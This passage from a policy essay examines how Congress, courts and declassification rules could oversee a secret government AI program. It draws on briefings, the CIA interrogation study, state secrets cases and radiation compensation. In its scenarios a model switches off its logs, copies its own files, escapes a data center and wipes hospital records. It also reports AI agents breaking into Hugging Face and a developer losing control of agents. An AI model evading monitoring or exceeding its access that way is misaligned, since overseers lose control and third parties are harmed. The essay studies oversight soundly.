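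Training a model is probably not a covert action, because it doesn't influence anything abroad. Using the model to sabotage a foreign network could be one. But a 2018 law treats secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which the covert action rule excludes. If an intelligence agency trained the model and the military used it, the intelligence committees might oversee the training and the armed services committees the attacks. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has complained about this kind of split in space programs, where walls between military and intelligence special access programs "impede oversight". It has relied on the defense committees' consent for one-time access to some military programs.

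Deeks suggests treating high-risk AI like covert action, but unless Congress changed the notification rule, the president could choose to inform only eight of its members.

By contrast, a 2021 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* bars the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within the committees' jurisdiction. Officials could still dispute which programs fall within that jurisdiction, as the Energy Department has done with its safety board.

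### Briefings without experts

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's secret program of surveillance without warrants. Only a handful of members knew about it. Afterward he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not show the letter to a typist. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy in a safe. The program continued, and the public learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005.

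A senator who was told in the same way about a model switching off its logs would be at least as confused. The administration could later say that it had informed Congress, though the senator would have had no way to check whether the explanation made sense.

Small briefings protect secrets, and some operations would fail if forty people knew about them. But including a cleared engineer for each party would add only two people to each briefing, a modest risk for a program that already employs hundreds.

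### Budgets, hearings, subpoenas and reports

Holding office entitles members of Congress to see secrets their work requires without a clearance, but their staff need one. Each intelligence committee employs only a few dozen people to cover 18 agencies and offices, and most are lawyers, budget analysts or former intelligence officers. In the House, aides in members' personal offices have generally been unable to access compartmented intelligence, so members who are not on the intelligence committee have almost nobody to advise them on it.

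| Tool | What it could do in the example program | Cleared staff | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | Hold back the money for the full training run | A budget analyst admitted to every compartment | Enough to judge whether a milestone means anything |
| Classified annex | Require a passed logging test before money moves | Someone to draft the condition and check compliance | High, since managers can easily pass a badly worded test |
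| Closed hearing | Make managers answer in person | A few people to prepare questions | High, or members may accept the first answer |
| Subpoena | Compel records and testimony | Lawyers, and people to read what arrives | Enough to know which records should exist |
| Required report | Bring news that nobody thought to ask for | One careful reader | Enough to notice what is missing |

Congress's strongest tool is its control over funding. An intelligence agency may spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, with some exceptions for shifting funds, and may not spend on an activity for which Congress has denied money. A classified annex to the annual intelligence bill contains the details, and the annex's spending schedule has the force of law. But the annual defense spending acts usually treat the intelligence money they provide as authorized until an intelligence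 bill passes, so an agency that dislikes the intelligence committees' conditions can sometimes rely on the appropriations committees instead.

Any senator may read the Senate committee's annex under its security rules, but that does not mean many will. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the secret estimate on Iraq's weapons before they voted on the war.

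Subpoenas work poorly against agencies. The law that lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court does not cover executive officials who refuse on grounds of government privilege. The executive branch can also sue to block a subpoena to a private company, such as the one in the example program. In 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T's records of national security wiretaps, the Justice Department sued to stop the company from handing them over. The appeals court told the two sides to negotiate, and they eventually settled. A similar dispute could delay a committee's access to a model's logs by a year.

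### Why few members do this work

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished between "police patrol" oversight, in which members of Congress go looking for problems, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for citizens, companies or the press to complain. Members usually prefer fire alarms, which take less time and please the people who complained. Hardly any outsiders can raise an alarm about a secret program, so Congress has to look for problems itself.

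Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, explained in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) why members of Congress rarely conduct routine oversight of intelligence agencies. Voters seldom reward it, few interest groups care about it, and members can't announce classified successes. She also argued that Congress has kept the intelligence committees weak by leaving most control of intelligence spending with the appropriations committees and by limiting how long members can serve on the intelligence committees. The House still generally limits its members to eight years. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, has now been on its committee for more than 25 years, so some members do build expertise without much electoral reward.

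Voter concern about AI may give members of Congress stronger incentives to oversee it. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But this concern mostly rewards public work on jobs, electricity bills and chatbots. A member who spent a week reading classified material about monitoring failures could not mention it in a campaign advertisement.

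### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once built a committee with the expertise and power to oversee a secret technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused in intelligence law. Unlike other joint committees, the committee could send bills directly to both chambers. Its members often served for many years, and its staff knew the subject well. In 1963 the scholars Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

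The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used much of its power to push for more nuclear weapons and technology. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Harry Truman to build the hydrogen bomb and then to expand weapons production. Members championed Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarines, which succeeded, and a nuclear-powered bomber, which cost about $1 billion before President John F. Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, named for two members, limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. During these years the weapons plants were releasing pollution that neighbors learned about only decades later. The committee had a right to the Atomic Energy Commission's information, but it did not force the plants to accept an outside safety regulator.

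The committee did hold serious public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957, when the commission was playing down the danger. Committees that work in public also promote what they oversee, as farm-state members do on the agriculture committees, so secrecy was not the only reason for its enthusiasm. But members who liked nuclear power, or had a nuclear site in their state, tended to seek seats, and no rival committee had the knowledge to contradict them. By the 1970s many members of Congress thought the committee was too close to the industry. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

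### The Senate's study of CIA interrogation

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's interrogation program shows that a determined committee can get information from an unwilling agency, but that doing so can take years. The CIA began the program in 2002. For the first four years it told the committee's leaders about its methods, but most members got their first briefing on September 6, 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

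In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. The CIA would not send its records to the Senate, so committee staff worked in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on computers the agency had set up. Contractors screened more than six million pages before the staff could see them. In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already received were disappearing. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, later said the CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages and had eventually apologized. The White House held back about 9,400 more while it considered whether they were privileged.

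The staff also found internal CIA drafts that seemed to support their conclusions and contradict the agency's official reply. They took printed copies to a safe in the Senate. The CIA said the staff had no right to the drafts, and in January 2014 its employees searched the committee's part of the computer system. An agency lawyer then reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. That July, the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. The director, John Brennan, apologized, but a review board he appointed recommended no discipline, and prosecutors charged no one on either side.

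The study ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary in December 2014. Former CIA leaders and most of the committee's Republicans called it one-sided, partly because the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. A criminal inquiry at the time made interviews difficult. The cables and emails still let the staff check what officials had told Congress, which no briefing could have done.

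An AI inquiry on the same timetable would come far too late, and it would depend even more on the agency's computers. Before staff open the first file in the example program, the committee and the agency should agree in writing that the Senate controls the staff's computers, that nobody removes a record without notice, and that the staff keep in the Senate's safe an index of everything they receive.

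### Briefings and bills in 2026

Congress's knowledge of frontier AI still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week. After another session, on models whose safeguards had been defeated, Republican Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

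These briefings were useful, but they were voluntary and concerned the companies' own products. In the example program, the company would need the agency's agreement before telling a committee anything. Even Congress's leaders have had to ask for information about the government's own tests. In September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, requested a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). It is unclear whether he got it.

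Section 705 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, would require the director of national intelligence to send the intelligence committees recurring reports on any novel use of AI before agencies deploy the technology. Other sections would require a review of the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, rules for AI agents, and research on whether agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. The bill also includes provisions on whistleblowers and an NSA test-bed.

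Section 705 has a serious gap for the example program because the report is due before deployment. The model could go through two years of training, switch off its logs and copy its own files before anyone deployed it. Officials would also have to decide whether the use was novel, and they may not think it is if a new model does an old job better. Congress could close most of the gap by requiring a report before any training run that would use more than a set amount of computing power.

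The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May. Wyden, one of the three, called it "a dramatic retreat" from years of oversight. He had proposed two amendments to the classified annex about activities that worried him. The majority ruled that he had missed the deadline and refused to vote on them. Wyden replied that he had submitted them five days ahead and could not recall the committee ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, joined him in objecting to the process and the activities. They can't tell the public what the activities are, so outsiders can't judge who was right. The dispute shows that members can know about a secret program, object to it, and still fail to get a debate in closed session.

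The House committee's version would fund wider use of frontier models in spying and cyber operations and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, ExecutiveGov reported. Its summary mentions no equivalent of section 705. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, although Congress often attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defense act around then.

Bills on private developers have also moved slowly. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with Democratic support. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill grew out of the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After OpenAI's agents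 broke into Hugging Face, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which covered that month.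 None of these bills seems to have passed, and they face the same January deadline as S. 4615. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

A law on private developers might do little about a secret government program. The published description of the FRONTIER Act covers companies' duties, which might not apply to an agency that trains its own model.

### A joint committee, a shared subcommittee or a technical office

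Several Democrats want Congress to create a new committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a November 19 letter, Hickenlooper (2026) suggested one that would complement the existing committees. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, proposed a joint committee and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress also favors a joint committee, because of the danger from AI that automates AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

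A joint committee could keep overseeing a program that moved from the intelligence agencies to the Pentagon. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one of two options, but Congress did not create it. Existing committees rarely give up power. If they did, the new committee might attract AI enthusiasts and members with data centers in their states, and come to promote AI as the earlier committee promoted atomic energy. Congress could reduce this risk by rotating some seats and letting the older committees keep their access.

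A shared subcommittee would be easier to set up. Members of the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees would oversee AI programs together and report back to their own committees. The House tried something similar in 2007 with a panel of appropriations and intelligence members that studied intelligence spending. The panel could only make recommendations, and a new majority ended it in 2011. An AI subcommittee would need the power to put conditions on funding, because agencies could otherwise ignore it.

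Neither arrangement provides Congress with engineers. The Office of Technology Assessment advised all of Congress from 1972 to 1995, under a board with equal numbers from each party. It also worked with classified material, producing both classified and public versions of its 1988 study of President Reagan's missile defense plan. In the public version, the office warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Republicans closed the office to save money, and critics had long complained that its reports arrived too late for the debates they were meant to inform.

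A cleared technical office seems the best of the three to start with. It would help every committee, whichever legal category a program fell into, and no committee would have to give anything up. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year. That comes to $25 million over the example program's two and a half years, or about 0.4% of its $6 billion budget. The office would have no power of its own, so it would work best alongside a shared subcommittee that could withhold money. Congress would also have to give the office's staff a legal right to enter special access programs, because agencies could otherwise delay their access.

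Hickok and Rotenberg, who work on AI policy, criticized Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in off-the-record sessions in 2023. Their objection is strong for general AI policy, which involves few secrets. A committee would have to discuss the details of the example program in closed session, but it could hold public hearings on the tests any government model must pass.

### What members should receive about the example program

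The intelligence committees need information early enough to change a decision. The agency could agree to the following schedule when it first requests funding.

| When | What members receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the first money moves | Purpose, legal category, independent cost estimate, required tests, and who may waive them | Refuse the money or attach conditions |
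| 30 days before the full training run | Outside test results, the managers' forecast, and the evaluators' own report | Hold back the $3 billion |
| Every three months during training | Waived tests, changed benchmarks, staff objections, and unanswered requests from evaluators and auditors | Call managers to a hearing |
| Within 24 hours of a serious incident | What happened, and whether the model is still running | Ask for a pause |
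| Within 7 days | Probable cause, and which other systems share the weakness | Press the agency to warn others |
| Within 60 days | A full account, with separate comments from evaluators and the inspector general | Change the budget or the law |

All members of both committees should get a short version of each item. The technical details can go to a smaller group, as long as it includes a cleared engineer working for each party. The evaluators should send their reports to the committees directly, so that managers can't soften them first.

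The agency and the committees also need to define a serious incident beforehand. Current law requires agencies to report a "significant intelligence failure", a phrase that a lawyer could read as excluding a model's misbehavior in a test. A list of reportable incidents would prevent that, and could include any case in which a model disables its monitoring, copies its own files or gains unauthorized access.

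The 24-hour notice will contain mistakes, because engineers won't yet know the cause. Members should expect corrections and not punish them, or managers will wait to report until they are certain. To detect a late notice, the inspector general can compare its date with that of the first internal message about the incident. If engineers were discussing the missing logs three weeks before Congress heard, the committees should find out who decided to wait.

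## Bringing a secret program before the courts

Congress can cut the example program's budget, but it has no quick way to compensate people the program harms. Courts can award damages, order a defendant to change its conduct and make both sides hand over evidence. Suppose the program's model escapes the data center during a test and wipes a hospital's records. If a private company had been testing its own model, the hospital could sue and demand the test logs. The hospital would have to overcome five obstacles to do the same against a secret program.

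### From the damage to the courtroom

The hospital first has to learn who harmed it. Its technicians might find traces of an intruder, but probably nothing that links the intruder to a US agency. A victim who wants damages from the federal government generally has two years to file a claim with the responsible agency. This period usually starts when the victim should have discovered the injury and its cause, so secrecy doesn't always make the victim miss the deadline, but the program may have deleted its logs by the time the victim files.

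A plaintiff in federal court must next show standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The hospital could show this once it knew the source of the attack. People who only fear a secret program have much more trouble. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government would intercept their messages. They lacked proof because the government kept its targets secret. Anyone who sued to stop a dangerous training run before an accident would probably fail for the same reason.

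The third obstacle is immunity, because nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many negligence suits, but not to those over "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgment. The agency would argue that it had to balance the speed of training against the cost of containing the model. That argument fails if staff broke a specific, mandatory rule, such as a ban on connecting test machines to the internet, so precise safety rules make it easier for future victims to sue. The hospital could sue the company instead, but contractors who follow the government's detailed specifications often share some of its protection.

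If the suit survives, the government can claim the state secrets privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must make the claim formally, after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The more the hospital needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but need cannot overcome a valid claim. The hospital may continue with its other evidence, but it loses if that evidence is too weak, if the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defense, or if the subject of the whole case is a secret. Chesney (2007) argued in a court brief that dismissal is a frequent result.

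Finally, the hospital's lawyers cannot read classified evidence without clearances and a need to know, and the government decides on both. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued over what he said was his abduction and mistreatment by the CIA. He proposed that his lawyers get clearances and that the court try the case in private. An appeals court refused in 2007 and upheld the dismissal of his suit.

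### Why freedom of information requests fail

The hospital might try to get the records before suing. Anyone can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, and someone whose request an agency refuses can sue without showing any other injury. But requests for classified records usually fail. Since 1974, judges have had explicit power to read such records in private and decide whether the agency classified them properly, but they normally accept the agency's sworn statement that disclosure would cause harm if it is plausible. The requester has to argue against that statement without seeing the record.

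A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities. Agencies can also refuse to say whether a record exists. This is called a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine, and an agency would probably give one if asked about an unacknowledged AI program. The act generally doesn't cover the company's own files unless the agency has obtained or controls them.

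Requesters have a better chance of obtaining secret records when officials have already discussed the subject publicly. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the release of much of a Justice Department memo about killing an American citizen in a drone strike, partly because officials had publicly discussed its reasoning. This does little for a requester if no official has acknowledged that the program exists.

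### The crash behind the privilege

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire in flight and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been on a "highly secret mission", but it offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified.

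The trial judge ordered the Air Force to show him the documents in private. When it refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the Air Force had made a valid claim of privilege and that the lower court could not penalize it for withholding the documents. The Court said the trial judge should not have insisted on reading the report, even alone, because there was a reasonable danger that it would mention the secret equipment and the widows had not tried questioning the survivors. The Court did not forbid private review in other cases, and it sent this one back without deciding who had caused the crash. The widows then settled for 75% of the original award.

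In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned through an internet search that the Air Force had declassified its accident reports, and she ordered the one on the crash. The report described negligence but gave no details of the secret equipment, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud on court*. The Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires. The Reporters Committee's *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based on false record* adds that errors by the base commander, mechanics and crew contributed to the crash.

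The families believed that the Air Force had lied to hide its negligence. After the Supreme Court declined to reopen the case in 2003, they sued again, alleging fraud on the court, and lost. In *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005), the appeals court held that the Air Force's claim could reasonably cover the workings of the B-29, which the report did describe. The widows' lawyers had read the claim that way in the 1950s. The report also identified the squadron running the project and the need for a plane that could fly above 20,000 feet, details that might have interested a Soviet spy.

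That ruling does not show that the secrecy was necessary. The families had to prove deliberate fraud by very strong evidence, so the Air Force needed only one reasonable interpretation under which its statements were true. The interpretation the court accepted differed from the Supreme Court's reasoning in 1953, which relied on the secret equipment, not the bomber. A judge who had read the report could probably have released the pages about the engine and withheld the rest.

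### Burning waste at Groom Lake

In 1994, former workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51, and the widows of two colleagues filed two linked lawsuits. They claimed that open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned workers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). They asked the courts to enforce the hazardous waste law against the Air Force and make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect the site.

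The Air Force claimed the privilege over ten kinds of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". It argued that individually harmless details could together reveal a secret, since a list of chemicals might show what a stealth aircraft was made of. In *Kasza v. Browner* (Rymer, 1998), an appeals court read the classified explanations in private and accepted this argument. The court held that the suit against the Air Force had to end because its "very subject matter" was a state secret. It also held that the privilege applied even though the waste law had its own procedure for presidential exemptions.

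The workers did better against the EPA. After they sued, the agency inspected the site, and the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste. The court therefore held those claims moot, meaning it had nothing left to order. The workers never saw the results, because President Clinton exempted the site from having to publish classified information, but the trial judge found that their suit had produced the inspection. A similar suit could get cleared inspectors into the example program only if Congress first passed a law requiring inspections.

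One of the three judges, A. Wallace Tashima, objected to the ruling on presidential exemptions. Under the waste law, a president must renew an exemption every year and report it to Congress, while a department head can claim the privilege without doing either. The Supreme Court later ruled much as the majority had, in a case about a surveillance law, *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). If Congress wants an AI safety law to override the privilege, it should say so explicitly.

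Similar information later became public. *Groom Lake-Related Environmental Data Found Online* (Aftergood, 2006) describes an Air Force safety manual that listed the hazardous byproducts of burning aircraft wreckage. This weakens the case for treating all such data as secret, although the manual did not show what workers had burned at Groom Lake.

### Who was to blame for the A-12

Secrecy can also cost the government money. After the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth bomber in 1991, its builders challenged the finding that they had defaulted on the contract. They said the government had failed to share vital knowledge from earlier stealth aircraft programs. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to two of those secret programs, and four of the ten had access at the most sensitive level.

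At a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were authorized to know. Copies of the transcript circulated for a month before security officials noticed. A second leak followed in July, and the trial court ended the inquiry into what the government had known.

In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that when the government accuses a contractor of breach and a judge dismisses the contractor's plausible defense to protect state secrets, both sides keep the money and property they had on the day they filed suit. The government therefore could not recover the $1.35 billion it demanded, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion a lower court had awarded them. The Court did not decide who was to blame. In 2014 the companies settled the remaining dispute by giving the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding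 credits worth about $400 million.

The Court suggested that contractors plan for this risk when they negotiate the timing of payments. A later lawsuit might leave the money with whoever already had it, so in the example program the company would want to be paid early, and the agency would want to withhold as much as possible until the model passed its tests.

### Dead sheep and cancer in Utah

In the spring of 1953, more than 4,000 sheep died after grazing downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. Their owners sued, and in 1956 Judge A. Sherman Christensen ruled that they had not proved that fallout was the cause. He did find the government careless. He recalled in his later opinion in *Bulloch v. United States* that nobody had warned the herders or tried to find out where the sheep were.

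After new documents emerged around 1980, the judge found in 1982 that the government had deceived him by withholding evidence and pressing veterinarians to change their opinions, and he ordered a new trial. An appeals court reversed him the next year, and its full bench again ruled against the ranchers in 1985, holding that they had not shown fraud on the court. After this case and *Reynolds*, victims of a secret AI program should not expect a second trial just because the files eventually come out.

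Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over cancers they attributed to fallout. In 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins ruled for the plaintiffs in ten of 24 test cases, largely because officials had failed to warn people and measure their exposure properly. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because it considered those failures part of the government's discretionary policy. The government did not need the state secrets privilege to win, so removing the privilege alone would not guarantee a remedy for people harmed by classified AI.

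### Paying victims without a trial

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, $75,000 to people who had taken part in tests, and $100,000 to uranium miners. Claimants had to prove where they had been and that they had a listed disease, but not that anyone had been careless or that radiation had caused their illness. By the time the program expired in June 2024, the Justice Department had approved more than 40,000 claims worth more than $2.6 billion.

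Congress revived the program in July 2025, raised most of these payments to $100,000, and made many more downwinders eligible, including residents of New Mexico, where the first atomic test took place. People who lived near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska can claim smaller amounts. The deadline for claims is December 31, 2027.

A separate law, passed in 2000, covers workers in the nuclear weapons complex. It provides $150,000 and medical care for illnesses such as cancers linked to radiation, and later amendments added payments for illnesses caused by other toxic substances. The program had paid more than $25 billion by the mid-2020s. Scientists normally estimate each cancer patient's radiation dose. Missing records usually help the defendant in court, but under this program the government can presume that work caused certain cancers when records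 are too poor to estimate a dose.

Congress still decides who gets paid. Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990) reported that a House committee removed the ranchers from the 1990 compensation bill. The bill's sponsor, Wayne Owens, said Congress simply did not want to deal with the sheep.

### California's suit against OpenAI, if the work were secret

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for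 a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The table assumes that OpenAI had done the same work under a classified government contract.

| Claim | Evidence California could still get | Main obstacle | Could it proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled people about its safeguards | Its public promises | Secret records would show what it really did | Perhaps, if the promises also covered its public models |
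| It tested dangerous models carelessly | Very little | The privilege, and any government approval of the tests | Probably not |
| Its testing is a public nuisance | Records from the computers its agents attacked | Proving whose agents they were | Perhaps, if the government acknowledged the attack |

The nuisance claim has the best chance because some of the evidence belongs to the victims. But Hugging Face's records might show only that an unknown AI broke in. California would also struggle to prove that the danger was continuing, since the figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI and would probably be classified.

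The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, so OpenAI could not claim it. The Justice Department would have to intervene to claim it, and might decline if the agency thought OpenAI had hidden the problem from the agency too. Even if California won, a judge would struggle to supervise changes to secret tests. An order to pay penalties or give up profits would be easier to enforce.

If an agency had run the agents with its own staff, California could not use its nuisance law against the federal government without Congress's consent. Hugging Face could seek damages under the Tort Claims Act, but it would face the same immunity that blocked the cancer patients' claims.

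### What would help the hospital

Private review by a judge is the easiest improvement, since only one or two more people would read the secret evidence. It would probably have been enough in *Reynolds*, because anyone can understand that a heat shield was missing. An AI model's logs are harder to understand, and a judge who hears only from the agency may not notice that six hours of them are missing. The judge would need a technical expert who has a security clearance and was not chosen by the agency.

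Cleared lawyers could question the agency's account on the hospital's behalf. The A-12 leaks show the risk of this, but the first leak came from a witness answering both sides' questions. Better control of depositions might have prevented it. As a compromise, Britain allows a security-cleared "special advocate" in some civil cases to see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but the advocate generally cannot discuss that evidence with them. The hospital would at least have someone asking about the missing hours, even if its own engineers could not suggest follow-up questions.

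A special court could have secure rooms, cleared experts and judges who understand AI. The closest American example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance. It usually hears only from the government, although since 2015 it has been able to call on a panel of outside advisers in important cases. A court for AI would need someone to argue against the agency in every case, or its judges could come to rely on the agency's view of what is dangerous. There might also be too few cases to justify a separate court, and ordinary judges could use secure rooms and cleared experts too.

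A no-fault compensation scheme could pay the hospital without a public trial, but it would not establish what went wrong or make anyone fix it. Because AI has no equivalent of a list of radiation-linked cancers, a panel with security clearances would have to decide whether the model had caused the damage. If the money came from the program's own budget, managers would have more reason to prevent another escape.

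I would start with private review and cleared experts, then send the hospital to such a panel if the privilege ended its suit. Congress could also let judges treat negligence as proved when an agency refuses to show them the evidence, as the trial judge did in *Reynolds*. The agency might sometimes pay for damage it did not cause, and some plaintiffs would bring weak claims, hoping it would rather pay than open its files. To discourage such claims, the law could require plaintiffs to show real damage and some independent evidence of its source before the rule applied.

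## Reporting to the public and declassifying records

A compensation panel could pay the hospital without anyone outside learning that the example program's model had escaped. To tell the public more, the government can publish regular unclassified reports while a program runs and declassify the program's records later. Reports can arrive early enough to influence a budget vote, but readers have to trust the officials who wrote them. Declassified records are better evidence of what officials knew, though they usually come out after those officials have retired.

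### Automatic declassification after 25 years

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) declassifies records on December 31 of the 25th year after they were created, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". A 2027 report on the logging failure would stay secret until the end of 2052.

The rule covers only records with permanent historical value. Agencies may destroy many others on a schedule, and a data center's detailed logs could easily be among them. The rule also excludes Restricted Data, so a warhead detail that the model derived could stay secret indefinitely.

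The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that an agency head can propose to exempt specific information on any of nine grounds. The grounds cover information such as the identities of human sources, codebreaking systems and the technology of current weapons. An interagency panel decides whether to approve each proposal, and it has approved some exemptions at 50 and 75 years. One ground protects current weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The agency could use this ground for the stray password in 2052 only if some system still had the same flaw.

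Many records come out later than the rule suggests. President Bill Clinton introduced automatic declassification in 1995, but David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* found that later presidents postponed the deadlines and added exemptions, and that relatively few high-level records had reached the public. In December 2009, President Barack Obama gave the National Archives four years to clear a backlog of about 400 million pages. Staff roughly met that deadline, but many of the pages still needed indexing before anyone could read them. In fiscal year 2015, agencies reviewed about 87 million pages and declassified about 37 million.

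Congress can take even longer to release its records. The records of the Church Committee, which investigated intelligence abuses in 1975 and 1976, became eligible for release only in October 2026, and they must first go through a declassification review. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has told the CIA to give them priority and supports using AI to speed up the review.

Twenty-five years is a very long time to wait for records about AI, though it may be reasonable for a spy's name. If a US agency had trained GPT-3 in secret in 2020, the records would be due for declassification at the end of 2045, although developers had moved on to much more capable models within about three years. The example program's records would be available to historians in 2052, too late for any engineer to use the warning in them.

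The order tells officials to set an earlier date or event for declassification if they can. Otherwise, they must use ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to need it. The example program's guide could schedule most safety records for release two years after the agency retires the model, and keep only the training methods secret for longer.

### The intelligence budget

Until 1997 the government kept even the total intelligence budget secret. That year, facing a lawsuit from the Federation of American Scientists, the CIA disclosed a total of $26.6 billion. It soon stopped disclosing the total, and in 1999 a court accepted its argument that revealing yearly changes could help foreign governments. In 2007 Congress required disclosure. The Federation lists the total for fiscal year 2007 as $43.5 billion and the first published budget request, in 2011, as $55 billion.

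The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027. *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, rules out releasing any other classified figures from that budget. The public can now debate the overall size of intelligence spending, but its division among agencies and programs is still secret. No official seems to have shown that disclosing the total caused any harm.

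A published total can conceal a large program. ODNI had requested the same $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2026. The example program would cost about $2.4 billion a year, or 3% of that, so managers could fund it from other programs' budgets without changing the published figure. The Pentagon could also fund it from its separate military intelligence budget. The request for that budget rose by 49%, to $50 billion, according to a wire story in the Malay Mail (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives no breakdown either.

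### Surveillance statistics

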